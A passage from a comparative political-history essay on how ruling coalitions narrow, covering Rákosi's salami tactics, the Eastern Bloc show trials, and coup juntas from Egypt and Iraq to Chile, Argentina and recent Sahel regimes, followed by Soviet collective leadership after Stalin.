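Rákosi described these methods in an address to a party training course on 29 February 1952, and a Hungarian journal printed the address in March. He said that the Communists had made the Smallholders expel one group of members after another, and that "this work we called 'Salami Tactics'". He may not have invented the phrase. A dictionary entry reproduced in Popik's *Salami Tactics* traces the image to June 1947, when people in Budapest were saying that Rákosi had eaten the last of the salami. *Salami and Reparations* quotes a translation in which Rákosi says that "in those days this was called" salami tactics, but not who called it that.

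Rákosi applied the same step-by-step method to policy. The Communists first asked for state control of the banks and later for the nationalisation of the largest ones. They took over industry in four or five steps, beginning with the mines. In the land reform of 1945, they set the lower limit for confiscation high enough to spare most of the richer peasants, who then had little reason to defend the great landowners. Rákosi explained that a modest first demand kept opponents from joining forces. According to Time magazine's report on his speech, he advised keeping them "perplexed and hesitating".

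Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, argues that commentators later imposed this pattern on events that were much more muddled and opportunistic. A contributor to H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXII-4* likewise reads the historian Norman Naimark's work as evidence that Stalin had no blueprint for conquering the region. Rákosi was speaking to party students after he had won, so he had good reason to present improvisation as strategy. But the Smallholders expelled the 21 deputies months before Stalin adopted his harder line, so the Hungarian Communists were already attacking their partners piecemeal by then, even if nobody had planned all the later steps.

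### Why the partners did not unite

The Smallholders and Social Democrats together held 314 of the 409 elected seats in Hungary's first postwar parliament. But the Social Democrats wanted many of the same reforms as the Communists and at first saw the Smallholders' right wing as the obstacle to them. The Smallholders' left wing openly supported the demand for expulsions. By Rákosi's account, the Social Democrats sided with the Smallholders over the alleged conspiracy, but that was nearly a year after the first expulsions.

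The Smallholders also had a reason to wait, because they expected Soviet troops to leave within months of a peace treaty. Giving up some deputies to stay in office until then was a reasonable gamble. The Communists had an incentive to act before the troops left, like the rulers in Sudduth's model who purge their allies while those allies are temporarily weak. Hungary signed the treaty on 10 February 1947, and Soviet soldiers seized Kovács fifteen days later. The troops stayed because the treaty let the Soviet Union guard its supply lines to its forces in Austria.

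A united opposition would mainly have given the Smallholders more votes in a parliament where they already had a majority, and it would still have had no soldiers. The armistice and the peace treaty allowed Hungary an army of 65,000 to 70,000 men, but until 1948 it had only 12,000, mostly scattered in small border patrols. Budapest had no garrison. Rákosi said that the Communists had deliberately kept the army small while they were busy elsewhere.

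With Soviet backing, the Communists were probably strong enough to expel all their partners in 1945. A far-sighted player in the game of expulsion would have done so, but the Communists also had to reassure foreign governments and rebuild the economy, which the game leaves out. They needed engineers and managers who would not yet have worked for a one-party state. They also avoided discussing the "dictatorship of the proletariat" in public because the phrase would have alarmed their partners.

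### Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania

Communists also controlled the police in these three countries. Czechoslovakia otherwise differed most from Hungary. Soviet troops left Czechoslovakia in late 1945, and the Communists there became the largest party in 1946 with 38 per cent of the vote.

In February 1948 the Communist interior minister was replacing police commanders in Prague with his own people. Twelve ministers from three other parties resigned in protest, expecting President Edvard Beneš to refuse their resignations or call an election. The Social Democrats stayed in the government. The Communists organised mass demonstrations and armed a workers' militia, and after five days Beneš accepted the resignations. The three parties had acted together, but by resigning they gave up their ministries while the Communists kept control of the police.

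In Poland, Soviet troops had hunted down much of the non-communist resistance before a coalition formed. Stanisław Mikołajczyk, the leader of the main peasant party, joined the government in 1945, lost a rigged election in January 1947 and fled that October. In Romania, Soviet pressure forced King Michael to appoint a Communist-dominated government in March 1945. Kramer calls the role of other parties there mostly cosmetic. The police arrested the leaders of the largest peasant party in 1947, and the Communists made the king abdicate that December.

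Kramer reports that Soviet officials helped falsify the elections of 1946 and 1947 in Poland, Romania and Hungary. Of the three countries, only Hungary had first held a free national election, in which the Smallholders won a majority. The opposition in Poland and Romania never had the chance to prove its strength. The Smallholders' majority did not prevent the Communist takeover in Hungary, but it made the takeover slower and easier to trace.

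### Purges inside the parties

In June 1948 Stalin broke with Tito, the Yugoslav communist leader, who had won power largely with his own partisan army and resisted Soviet control. The other ruling parties soon began looking for Tito's supposed agents in their own ranks.

| Leader | Highest recent post | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| László Rajk | Interior minister, Hungary | Executed in October 1949 |
| Traicho Kostov | Deputy prime minister, Bulgaria | Executed in December 1949 |
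| Rudolf Slánský | General secretary, Czechoslovakia | Executed in December 1952 |
| Ana Pauker | Foreign minister, Romania | Lost her posts in 1952, arrested in 1953, released that year |
| Władysław Gomułka | General secretary, Poland | Lost that post in 1948, in prison from 1951 to 1954 |

Rajk ran the interior ministry during the attack on the Smallholders. Kimura (2012), in *The influence of L.Rajk's trial on Hungarian foreign policy*, records that the party suddenly moved him to the less important foreign ministry in August 1948. He lost control of the police with the move, and they arrested him nine months later, on 30 May 1949. In September he confessed in court to spying for Western powers and plotting to kill Rákosi.

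Kostov's trial followed that December. He withdrew his confession in open court, but the judges sentenced him to death. Slánský stood trial in Prague in November 1952 with thirteen co-defendants. *The Slansky Trial* (Bush, 2017) reports that the state executed eleven of the fourteen and imprisoned the other three for life. Eleven of the defendants were Jews, and the prosecution accused them of Zionism as well as loyalty to Tito.

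Pauker and Gomułka never stood trial. Pauker's main rival, the Romanian party leader Gheorghe Gheorghiu-Dej, removed her with Stalin's approval. But Stalin died a few weeks after her arrest, and she was free again by the spring. In Poland, Bolesław Bierut replaced Gomułka as party leader and later had him imprisoned. Gomułka returned to lead the party in October 1956.

Dewar (1953) argued in *The Modern Inquisition* that the common charge in these cases, "bourgeois nationalism", meant that Moscow suspected a leader of wanting even a little independence. This explanation fits Gomułka, who had spent much of the war in the Polish underground, better than it fits Slánský. Obedience to Moscow at best made a purge less likely, since Slánský was purged even though he had spent the war in the Soviet Union and had told the Czechoslovak parliament in the 1930s that Zinoviev and Kamenev deserved to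 die.

### How one confession led to the next trial

The organisers modelled their trials on the Moscow trials of the 1930s. Vukman (2022) explains in *Lazar Brankov* that they decided the result in advance and used physical or moral pressure to obtain confessions that fitted it. Prisoners often had to rewrite their life stories repeatedly until these matched the charge.

Confessions were more useful to prosecutors when they also implicated other people. Time magazine reported that Rajk told the court he had met Aleksandar Ranković, Tito's interior minister, on the Adriatic coast. Ranković had supposedly asked him to help overthrow the Hungarian government and kill its leaders. Prosecutors in other countries could now treat past dealings with Yugoslavia as evidence of treason, as they did in the case against Kostov. Rákosi also sent the Czechoslovak leader, Klement Gottwald, the names of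 Czechoslovak officials mentioned in the Hungarian investigation.

According to *Slánský Trial*, the Czechoslovak secret police set up a special unit to find enemies inside the party. They repeatedly tortured Otto Šling, a regional party leader, until he confessed to sabotage and named accomplices. In the first version of the plot, Šling's group intended to overthrow Slánský. The party's leaders were satisfied with this version, but Moscow was not, and a later one made Slánský the head of the conspiracy. The party gave Slánský its highest medal on 30 September 1951, and the police arrested him less than two months later.

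Lazar Brankov's case shows how little a prisoner's confession had to do with what he had done. Brankov was a Yugoslav diplomat in Budapest who sided with Stalin in October 1948. Vukman is certain that he did so out of conviction and with the knowledge of Soviet and Hungarian leaders. The police arrested him in June 1949 in Moscow, where Soviet officials had invited him, and he was tried with Rajk, accused of being Tito's agent. In 1953 Rákosi wanted to use him again in a trial of Gábor Péter, whose secret police had helped prepare the case against Brankov. When officials reviewed the Rajk trial in September 1954, Brankov first said he had defected at the Soviets' request, but two weeks later he said Ranković had ordered it.

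These trials did not convince everyone who watched them. A Czech worker who attended Slánský's trial said on Prague radio that the defendants had shown no emotion, even though they faced death. Lukes notes in *Rudolf Slansky* that this remark was meant to make the trial more credible but instead suggested that the prisoners had been turned into robots.

### How far Moscow drove the purges

Stalin's role in the purges is clearest in Prague. Lukes writes that Stalin concluded from secret reports that American agents were trying to arrange Slánský's defection, and pressed Gottwald to have Slánský arrested and destroyed. Gottwald and Slánský had been close friends and allies since the 1920s, but in Lukes's view Gottwald gave him up to save himself.

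The Hungarian evidence points more to the local leader, Rákosi. According to a memoir by Vladimir Farkas, a former secret police officer, cited in Barath (2008), Soviet investigators under General Belkin arrived in early July 1949, more than a month after Rajk's arrest. Kimura says historians now generally agree that Rákosi played the main role in preparing the trial, and finds signs that he asked Moscow for advice on it. Péter later testified that Rákosi had urged a reluctant Belkin to get a clear confession from Brankov. Péter was under interrogation and had good reason to blame others, but Aspects of History's *Mátyás Rákosi* also describes Rákosi as pushing to speed things up wherever he could.

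Local leaders could use Stalin's suspicions against their own rivals, which helps explain why the victims differed so much from country to country. But Stalin chose the enemy and the timing, and his officers carried the method from one capital to the next. The five purges are therefore closer to a single case with local variations than to five independent examples of ruling groups narrowing by themselves. Counting them separately would exaggerate how often such groups turn on their own members.

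The purges in Eastern Europe are evidence of how an outside patron affects a ruling group. Colleagues who can remove a leader have some leverage over him, but Rákosi and Gottwald depended mainly on Stalin. Any colleague Stalin trusted was a possible replacement, and a leader could prove his own loyalty by handing over a supposed traitor. In the group with weights of 3, 4 and 5, a patron who protected only one member made the others less safe. In Eastern Europe, nobody could count on Stalin's protection for long.

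### Rákosi loses the premiership

Rákosi became prime minister in August 1952 while remaining head of the party. After Stalin's death, the new Soviet leaders summoned him to Moscow in June 1953 and blamed him for Hungary's economic troubles and police terror. According to New World Encyclopedia's *Mátyás Rákosi*, he gave up the premiership to Imre Nagy to appease them. Within a few days, the Soviet leaders had made him share power, which his Hungarian colleagues had been unable to do.

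Nagy's position was no more secure. Georgy Malenkov, one of the Soviet leaders who had supported the change, lost his own premiership in February 1955. A month later the Hungarian Central Committee condemned Nagy for "rightist deviation", and he lost office in April. Rákosi, who still led the party, had shifted the blame for the terror onto Péter and the secret police. Kádár (2025) links this to Rákosi's political survival until 1956. In July of that year the Soviet leaders sent Anastas Mikoyan to Budapest to remove him, and Rákosi spent the rest of his life in the Soviet Union.

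## Coup coalitions in Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Chile

Rákosi and Gottwald could turn to Moscow for help against their colleagues. The men who seized power in Egypt in 1952, Iraq in 1968, Libya in 1969 and Chile in 1973 had no occupying army behind them, so each leader had to manage his partners with whatever he controlled at home. In the first three countries, one man eventually ruled with no one able to stop him. Fifteen years after the coup in Chile, the other commanders could still refuse General Augusto Pinochet something he badly wanted.

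### Egypt: Naguib, then Amer

The Free Officers were a secret group of Egyptian officers, most of them majors and lieutenant colonels in their thirties. They overthrew King Farouk in July 1952 and soon governed through a Revolutionary Command Council of fourteen men. Gamal Abdel Nasser, a 34-year-old lieutenant colonel, had organised the group, but its public face was Muhammad Naguib, an older general and war hero. Naguib became president when the council abolished the monarchy in June 1953. At the same time the council promoted Nasser's closest friend, Abdel Hakim Amer, from major to major general and gave him command of the armed forces.

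Naguib wanted real authority and an early return to parliamentary government. In February 1954 he resigned because the council kept deciding matters without him, and his colleagues accepted. Cavalry officers and crowds in Cairo protested, and the council reinstated him within days. Over the following weeks Nasser's side arrested many of the officers who had supported Naguib. In October a member of the Muslim Brotherhood shot at Nasser. The council accused Naguib of links with the Brotherhood and removed him on 14 November, confining him to a villa, and no regiment came to his defence.

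Amer was harder to remove because he controlled promotions and many officers owed him their careers. In 1962 Nasser tried to transfer control of senior promotions to a new presidential council. Amer resigned, his officers made clear that they supported him, and Nasser backed down. Nasser did not control his own army for the next five years, although he was the most popular politician in the Arab world.

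Israel's victory in June 1967 ended that stalemate by discrediting Amer and the officers around him. Nasser dismissed him and, in late August, had him arrested for plotting to recover his command. Amer died in custody on 14 September. The government said he had poisoned himself, but his family disputed this. When Nasser died three years later, only two of the other thirteen council members, Anwar Sadat and Hussein el-Shafei, still held high office, and neither had troops of his own.

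### Iraq: from partners to party comrades

The Baath Party governed Iraq for nine months in 1963 before its military partners ousted it. It retook power on 17 July 1968 with the help of two officers from outside the party. Abd al-Razzaq al-Nayif worked in military intelligence, and Ibrahim al-Daud commanded the Republican Guard, which protected the presidential palace. Nayif became prime minister and Daud defence minister under a Baathist president, General Ahmad Hasan al-Bakr.

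Their partnership lasted thirteen days. On 30 July, while Daud was visiting Iraqi troops in Jordan, Saddam Hussein and other armed party men seized Nayif at the palace after lunch and put him on a plane out of the country. Daud stayed abroad. In the game of expulsion, Nayif should have refused to help a party that would not need him two weeks later. He presumably thought that he and Daud were stronger than the party, and they may have been until Daud was away in Jordan and Nayif was unarmed.

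A Revolutionary Command Council of five Baathist officers, including Bakr, now ruled the country. Saddam, a 31-year-old civilian and relative of Bakr, built up the party's security service. In November 1969 the council expanded to fifteen members, mostly by adding civilians from the party leadership, which left the original five officers with a third of the seats. Saddam became the council's deputy chairman.

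Three of the five were no longer in power by the end of 1973. Hardan al-Tikriti lost the defence ministry in 1970, and gunmen killed him in Kuwait the following year. Salih Mahdi Ammash went abroad as an ambassador. Nadhim Kazzar, the head of internal security, killed Hammad Shihab after launching a plot of his own. Bakr remained president, but Saddam took over more and more of the work.

Bakr resigned on 16 July 1979, officially because of ill health, and Saddam succeeded him. Six days later Saddam summoned several hundred party officials to a hall in Baghdad, where a camera recorded the meeting. The council's secretary, Muhyi Abd al-Hussein Mashhadi, who had reportedly objected to Bakr's resignation, confessed to a conspiracy with Syria. Guards then led men out as their names were read aloud, 68 of them in the usual account. A special court acquitted 13, sent 33 to prison and sentenced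 22 to death, one of them in his absence. Five of the condemned belonged to the Revolutionary Command Council.

Saddam made party officials serve in the firing squads, which bound them to him as signing execution lists had bound Stalin's colleagues. The survivors also could not tell who else in the hall had informed on the dead. After that, nobody in the party could block Saddam, and he stayed in power until a foreign invasion removed him in 2003.

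### Libya: from twelve to five

The Libyan conspirators were the youngest of the four groups. Most were captains and lieutenants in their twenties, and Muammar Qaddafi was 27 when they overthrew King Idris on 1 September 1969. They formed a Revolutionary Command Council of twelve. In December they arrested the ministers of defence and the interior, who were more senior officers and had helped the new regime but did not sit on the council. As in Iraq, the conspirators first purged partners from outside their original group.

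One of the twelve died in a car accident in 1972. The rest split in August 1975, when Umar al-Muhayshi, the planning minister, fled to Tunisia after a failed plot. Abd al-Munim al-Huni also went into exile, and four others were detained or withdrew from politics. That left Qaddafi and four colleagues: Abd al-Salam Jallud, Abu Bakr Yunis Jabir, Mustafa al-Kharrubi and al-Khuwaylidi al-Humaydi.

All four kept important posts for many years, and Jabir was still with Qaddafi when both men were killed in October 2011. But there is little sign that they could overrule him after 1975. In 1977 Qaddafi announced that the people now governed directly through local congresses, and two years later he and the four gave up their formal offices. He went on ruling without a title, so his colleagues no longer had an office to dismiss him from.

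### Chile: first among four commanders

The junta that took power in Chile on 11 September 1973 consisted of the heads of existing organisations. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *Report on the Situation of Human Rights in Chile* lists its four members as Pinochet for the army, Admiral José Toribio Merino for the navy, General Gustavo Leigh for the air force and General César Mendoza for the Carabineros, the national police.

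Pinochet was an unlikely dictator. In his chapter on Chile in Larres, Patricio Silva notes that Pinochet had commanded the army for only 19 days at the time of the coup and had joined the conspiracy shortly before it. The plotters had kept their plans from him because they feared he was loyal to the elected president, Salvador Allende. Leigh thought he should head the junta because he had become a service chief before Pinochet. The others preferred Pinochet because the army was the oldest and most important service. Pinochet told an interviewer that the presidency of the junta would pass to Merino, then to Leigh, and so on.

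In June 1974 Chile's junta adopted a statute that gave executive power to its president, Augusto Pinochet, and left lawmaking to all four members. The statute set no limit on his term, and Silva points out that it gave the other three no means of removing him. In December they also made him president of the republic. Only Leigh objected. The statute required unanimous decisions, so his objection should have stopped the change, but Silva says the others overruled him.

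Pinochet's power came mainly from the army, which he continued to command after he became president. He decided which officers became generals and which retired, and he more than doubled the number of generals, from 25 in 1973 to 52 by 1985. The new secret police, the DINA, formally answered to the whole junta but in practice answered to Pinochet, who also used it to watch senior officers. Two army generals who had criticised its methods died in strange circumstances.

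### The dismissal of Leigh

Leigh continued to oppose Pinochet and the open-ended military government. According to Valenzuela (1997), in *La Constitución de 1980 y el Inicio de la Redemocratización en Chile*, he was against Pinochet's 1978 referendum, which asked Chileans to support "President Pinochet" in the face of foreign criticism over human rights.

A 1976 decree had exempted the four junta members from the ordinary rules on military retirement, so a member could leave only through death, resignation or permanent disability. On 24 July 1978 Pinochet, Merino and Mendoza declared Leigh unfit for office, although he was not ill. Valenzuela calls the declaration a questionable use of the legal texts. Most of the air force's generals left with Leigh, and for a few hours there was a real danger of fighting between the services.

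The expulsion game predicts that four near-equals will remove one of their number, but the Chilean junta did not shrink to three because the air force still needed a commander, and its commander had a seat on the junta. By 26 July the Santiago newspaper El Cronista (1978) was describing General Fernando Matthei as the new member.

The other founders' seats also remained after the founders left them. In 1981 Pinochet gave up the army's seat when he began a new term as president under the 1980 constitution, and chose a general to fill it. Mendoza had to resign in 1985 over the murder of three Communists, described in Lumen Learning's history of the period.

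| Service | Member in 1973 | Member in October 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Army | Pinochet | Humberto Gordon |
| Navy | Merino | Merino |
| Air force | Leigh | Matthei |
| Carabineros | Mendoza | Rodolfo Stange |

### Barros's argument for a collegial dictatorship

In *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship*, Barros disputes most scholars' view of Chile under Pinochet as a textbook case of one-man rule. He held that view when he began his research but changed his mind after reading the junta's papers, which include verbatim transcripts of its meetings from 1973 to 1990 and more than three hundred volumes on the passage of its laws. A retired officer lent him the transcripts a few volumes at a time.

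In Barros's account, the armed forces needed rules because they were three independent services and none wanted to be controlled by another. The rules of 1974 and 1975, which came out of a conflict among the commanders, gave Pinochet the presidency but gave every junta member a veto over legislation, so he could not make law alone. Pinochet later tried to take over legislation too, but the navy and air force commanders stopped him. Barros reads the 1980 constitution as the compromise that ended this dispute. It left the junta as it was, which outsiders mistook for a plan to prolong Pinochet's personal rule. *Personalization and Institutional Constraints* (2001), an earlier article on the same records, concludes more broadly that a dictatorship can be cohesive and long-lived without concentrating power in one person.

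Valenzuela sees the same rules as a triumph for Pinochet. Until 1981 Pinochet headed the executive and also sat in the legislature, which could not pass laws without his consent. The other commanders' advisers could do little to change what the executive had decided. Valenzuela considers it inconceivable that the officer corps could have forced a policy or an appointment on him.

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to, because a veto protects whatever arrangement is already in force. Once the other junta members had given Pinochet executive power in 1974, they could not take it back without his vote, and he could use the army, the secret police and the ministries without asking them to pass a law. But he needed all their votes to change the law or the constitution. Barros is therefore persuasive about legislation and the constitution, while Valenzuela is closer to the truth about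 day-to-day government.

Leigh's removal is the hardest fact to fit into Barros's argument, because it shows that the unanimity rule did not protect a member when the other three acted together. Still, Pinochet could not have removed Leigh by his own decree. He needed Merino and Mendoza to agree, and afterwards he had to work with another air force officer.

The constitution also changed what would happen if the commanders did nothing, because it required them to nominate a president in 1988 and put that person to a yes-or-no vote. Their power to nominate was limited. If the four commanders could not agree unanimously, the choice passed to an eight-member National Security Council, which decided by simple majority. Pinochet, the army's member of the junta and the three civilian officials would have made a majority of five. The commanders nominated Pinochet. But if the voters rejected him,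 the constitution allowed him only one more year before an open election, and he could not change that timetable without the junta.

### The night of the plebiscite

Chileans voted on 5 October 1988, and Pinochet lost by 54.7 per cent to 43. The National Security Archive (2018), which has published declassified American records of that week, reports that his supporters had planned to provoke street violence and use it as a pretext to annul the vote. The Carabineros spoiled the plan by refusing an order to lift their cordon against demonstrations in the capital.

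According to the US Defense Intelligence Agency's report *Chilean Junta Meeting the Night of the Plebiscite*, the government stopped sending official results to the other junta members early in the evening, so they followed the count through the opposition's figures. Matthei and Stange had already discussed, without Merino, what to do if Pinochet tried to overturn a defeat. On his way into the presidential palace, Matthei told journalists that the "no" side appeared to have won.

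The meeting began at 1:05 a.m. Pinochet was furious and had prepared a document for the others to sign that would give him extraordinary powers. He spoke of using them to have the armed forces seize the capital. Matthei refused, and when asked again, he told Pinochet that he had had his chance as the official candidate and lost. Stange and Gordon also refused. Gordon's refusal is the most surprising, since he held the army's seat and owed it to Pinochet. The report does not record what Merino said.

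The agency marked this report as unevaluated, and part of it comes from Matthei's own account of a scene in which he is the hero. His remark to the journalists is much better attested because many people heard it. It was also clever because it eased the coordination problem that Boix and Svolik describe. Once he had spoken publicly, each of his colleagues knew that at least one commander accepted the result, and that the others knew it too.

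It is less certain that the junta's veto stopped Pinochet. American diplomats, intelligence officers and soldiers had spent several days warning his government and the armed forces not to interfere with the vote, and he lost by more than 800,000 votes. The commanders also had little to fear from his defeat, because the constitution protected service chiefs from dismissal by a civilian president and let Pinochet stay at the head of the army until 1998. Even so, he called a meeting at one in the morning to get their signatures, a sign that his colleagues still mattered.

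By then the other commanders probably could not have removed Pinochet as head of the army, but they could block him. The ruling group had therefore shrunk, but not to one man. Svolik's distinction between contested and established autocrats does not fit this case well, because it is based on whether others can remove a leader, not whether they can block him.

### Argentina, where presidents came and went

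Argentina's three service chiefs took power in March 1976. They divided ministries and provinces among the army, navy and air force, and the junta kept the right to appoint and dismiss the president. General Jorge Videla was president from the start, but he gave up command of the army in 1978. By early 1979 all three founders had left the junta, and the new service chiefs had replaced them.

The next president, General Roberto Viola, lasted about nine months. Frantz and Ezrow (2011), in *The Politics of Dictatorship*, write that the junta overthrew him in 1981 because he had opened talks with union leaders and brought civilians into the cabinet. Viola had already handed command of the army to Leopoldo Galtieri, who now replaced him as president. Galtieri kept the army command as well as the presidency, as Pinochet did, but his fellow generals forced him out in June 1982, days after Argentina's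 surrender in the Falklands. A retired general then presided over the return to elections in 1983.

The regime killed thousands of its opponents, but its members did not kill one another, and a commander who lost a dispute could expect to return to private life.

An earlier Argentine ruler had tried to escape this kind of control. In August 1968 General Juan Carlos Onganía dismissed the heads of the army, navy and air force together, which Time magazine thought gave him near-absolute power. Less than two years later the new service chiefs removed him. The dismissals had left in place the posts from which commanders could threaten him. Pinochet avoided this danger in the army by keeping the command himself, but he still faced it in the air force, where Matthei took over Leigh's post.

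### What separates the two groups

Geddes and colleagues stress unity, and Frantz and Ezrow argue that the outcome depends largely on how well organised the group was before it seized power. Their account fits both Libya, where the conspirators were young friends who had just overturned the army's hierarchy, and the high commands of Chile and Argentina.

Iraq fits this pattern less well. The Baath was a disciplined party with cells, ranks, an army wing and years of experience underground, but this did not protect its leaders, because Saddam ran the part of the party that watched the rest.

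Written rules explain little on their own. Iraq's provisional constitution of 1970 made the Revolutionary Command Council the supreme body of the state, and Libya's constitutional proclamation of December 1969 did the same for its council. On paper, these councils had full authority over Saddam and Qaddafi. The Chilean rules meant more because each person they protected commanded thousands of armed men and could respond if someone broke the rules.

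Separate services seem to matter more, because they give several commanders forces that the leader does not command directly, and they provide a successor whenever he removes one of those commanders. In Egypt, Amer's power over the army was a real check on Nasser, but it rested on personal favours and friendships and disappeared with Amer. The Chilean air force had its own traditions, promotions and grievances, which remained after Leigh was removed.

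Rank and age probably helped too. All four Chilean commanders were in their fifties when they took power, with long careers and pensions to retire on. A lieutenant who overthrows his own generals has no such position to return to, and he has shown other lieutenants how to do the same. Qaddafi and his fellow officers had more to lose by stepping down and, because they were younger, more years in which to quarrel.

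These explanations are hard to separate because Chile and Argentina both had separate services, senior officers and working rules, while the other three countries mostly lacked all of them. Comparing Chile with Argentina is more informative because the two were roughly alike in these respects. They differed most clearly in how they handled retirement. Argentine commanders left on schedule, so none had time to fill the army with his own appointees. The Chilean junta exempted its members from retirement in 1976, and Pinochet commanded the army for almost 25 years.

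### Juntas formed since 2020

The juntas of the 2020s are too recent to show where they will end, but several have already lost founding members.

- **Mali.** Five colonels led the coup of August 2020. In May 2021 their leader, Assimi Goïta, arrested the interim president and prime minister after a reshuffle dropped two of the five from the cabinet. All five were still in senior posts when the government promoted them to general in October 2024.
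- **Burkina Faso.** Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba took power in January 2022. Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew him that September, and Damiba fled to Togo.
- **Guinea.** General Sadiba Koulibaly, once among the most powerful men in the junta that Mamadi Doumbouya had led since September 2021, was posted to Cuba as a diplomat in 2023. A military court convicted him of desertion in June 2024, and he died in custody that month.
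- **Niger.** General Abdourahamane Tiani, the head of the presidential guard, seized power in July 2023. There had been no comparable public break with the other leading officers by March 2025, when he took the oath as president for five years.

In Mali, the colonels first removed partners who were outside their own circle, as the Iraqi and Libyan groups had done. Goïta's colleagues also had an immediate reason to support him, because two of them had just lost their ministries.

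A coalition can break down even when its members command separate forces, as happened in Sudan. General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan of the army and Muhammad Hamdan Dagalo, who led a paramilitary called the Rapid Support Forces, carried out a coup together in October 2021. Each had his own troops, money and foreign allies, so neither could simply arrest the other. They then quarrelled over how soon the paramilitaries would come under the army's command, a change that would have left Dagalo defenceless. War broke out between the two forces on 15 April 2023, and Burhan formally dismissed Dagalo as his deputy a month later. In Chile, Pinochet did not try to merge the navy and air force into the army, so they never had to choose between submitting to its command and fighting it.

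## Collective leadership after Stalin and Mao, and its reversal in China

Chile's commanders each led a separate service before they ruled together, but the colleagues who outlived Stalin and Mao inherited states organised around one man and had to create most of their own protections.

The leaders who outlived Stalin and Mao had personal reasons to prevent another one-man dictatorship. Molotov's wife was still in custody when Stalin died in March 1953. Deng Xiaoping lost his posts twice under Mao, and his eldest son never walked again after falling from a window while Red Guards were holding him captive. A new dictator would endanger everyone else in the leadership. Just after the old one died, nobody could be sure of taking his place, so nearly all of them stood to gain from rules against one-man rule. Those rules were harder to keep once one leader became more powerful than the others.

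### The arrest of Beria

Stalin's heirs divided his offices among themselves. Georgy Malenkov at first was premier and also led the party's Secretariat. Nine days after Stalin's death he left the Secretariat, and Nikita Khrushchev then ran it. Beria took the interior ministry, which now included the secret police and supplied the Kremlin's guards.

In the first months after Stalin's death, Beria released more than a million prisoners and dropped Stalin's last big case, against a group of mostly Jewish doctors. His colleagues therefore had little reason to think he wanted to continue the terror. They feared his control of the police, and perhaps the files the police kept on them. Khrushchev sounded them out one at a time, which was dangerous because any of them could have warned Beria. Even Malenkov, Beria's closest ally, agreed to join the plot against him.

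On 26 June Malenkov opened a meeting of the Presidium, as the Politburo was called from 1952 to 1966. At his signal, Marshal Georgy Zhukov and several other armed officers came in and arrested Beria. The defence minister, Nikolai Bulganin, had used his own car to bring some of them past Beria's guards. A special court sentenced Beria to death in secret that December, and an officer shot him the same day.

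The survivors then weakened the office that had made Beria dangerous. In March 1954 they moved the security police out of the interior ministry into a new committee, the KGB. No serving KGB chairman became a full member of the party's top committee until 1973.

### The vote against Khrushchev in 1957

By June 1957 seven of the eleven full members of the Presidium wanted to remove Khrushchev. They resented his habit of acting without them, and Molotov, Malenkov and Kaganovich also had reason to worry about the consequences of his denunciation of Stalin. Khrushchev replied that only the Central Committee, which had elected him, could dismiss him.

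The party's rules supported Khrushchev, but he still had to get the Central Committee to Moscow before his opponents took over. Zhukov, now defence minister, provided military aircraft to bring members in from the provinces, and the KGB's chairman also sided with Khrushchev. *She Saved Him*, an article on the crisis, argues that historians have overlooked the part played by Ekaterina Furtseva, then a candidate member of the Presidium. Many members of the Central Committee were provincial secretaries who had risen under Khrushchev, and he had just moved much of the control of industry from Moscow to the regions.

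When the committee met, Zhukov told it that Stalin, Molotov and Kaganovich had approved the execution of more than 38,000 people in 1937 and 1938. Khrushchev had also called for arrests in those years, but his side chose which documents to read out. The committee expelled Molotov, Malenkov, Kaganovich and a younger ally, Dmitri Shepilov, from the leadership. Bulganin and Voroshilov had also voted against Khrushchev but kept their posts for a while, which helped to hide how close he had come to losing.

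Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov, who had been away in Yugoslavia and Albania. Like the coup plotters in Goldring and Matthews's data, Zhukov had shown that he could decide who ruled. In March 1958 Khrushchev replaced Bulganin as premier, so one man again led both the party and the government.

### How the losers fared

After Beria, the Soviet leaders did not execute another full member of the Presidium or Politburo.

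| Leader | Lost his seat | Next position | Died |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Malenkov | 1957 | Manager of a power station in Kazakhstan | 1988 |
| Molotov | 1957 | Ambassador to Mongolia | 1986 |
| Kaganovich | 1957 | Factory director in the Urals | 1991 |
| Zhukov | 1957 | Retirement | 1974 |
| Khrushchev | 1964 | Retirement | 1971 |
| Podgorny | 1977 | Retirement | 1983 |

According to Khrushchev, Kaganovich telephoned him after the defeat and asked not to be treated as Stalin would have treated him. Khrushchev had a selfish reason to agree. As in Egorov and Sonin's model, killing Molotov would have given Khrushchev's successors a reason to kill him.

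Mercy makes a threatened member of the leadership less desperate, but it can also make a plot more attractive. Khrushchev spared the men who had tried to remove him, which made the next attempt less frightening. In an invented example, office is worth 100 to a member, a pension is worth 30 and execution is worth nothing. If he does nothing, he has an even chance of keeping his office or being dismissed with a pension, so waiting is worth 65. If the leader shoots failed plotters, the member will join a plot only if its chance of success is above 65 per cent. If the leader pensions them off instead, a chance above 50 per cent is enough.

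### Khrushchev's removal and the Brezhnev years

That attempt came in October 1964. Leonid Brezhnev, Khrushchev's deputy in the party, and Nikolai Podgorny, another Central Committee secretary, had spent months talking privately to Central Committee members. The KGB's chairman, Vladimir Semichastny, supported them and controlled Khrushchev's bodyguards. They called Khrushchev back from a holiday on the Black Sea, and the Presidium criticised him for two days. This time he did not appeal to the Central Committee, which approved his retirement the same afternoon. According to his son, he told Mikoyan that nobody could have suggested retirement to Stalin, and that the end of that fear was his achievement.

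Torigian (2022), in *'You Don't Know Khrushchev Well'*, argues that Khrushchev's deputies took the risk of moving first only because they feared that he was about to end their careers. He describes an exceptionally powerful leader who did not bargain with potential rivals and whose deputies had put up with setbacks and broken promises for years. The usual explanation is instead that Khrushchev had failed too often, in farming, in Cuba and in his constant reorganisations.

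Khrushchev had given other officials similar fears. The party rules of 1961 required at least a quarter of the Central Committee and Presidium to be replaced at each regular election, and normally limited Presidium members to three terms. An exception for leaders of recognised authority would presumably have covered Khrushchev. A term limit with such an exception threatens the colleagues who might restrain a leader more than the leader himself. Brezhnev's leadership abolished the requirement in 1966.

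The Central Committee also resolved in October 1964 that one person should no longer be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became party leader and Alexei Kosygin became premier. Some Western observers expected the new leaders to turn on each other, as earlier Soviet leaders had. Brezhnev did become dominant. He moved Semichastny out of the KGB in 1967, pushed out several Politburo members and took over Podgorny's post as head of state in 1977. But he made none of the eight moves in the personalism index, and he never became premier.

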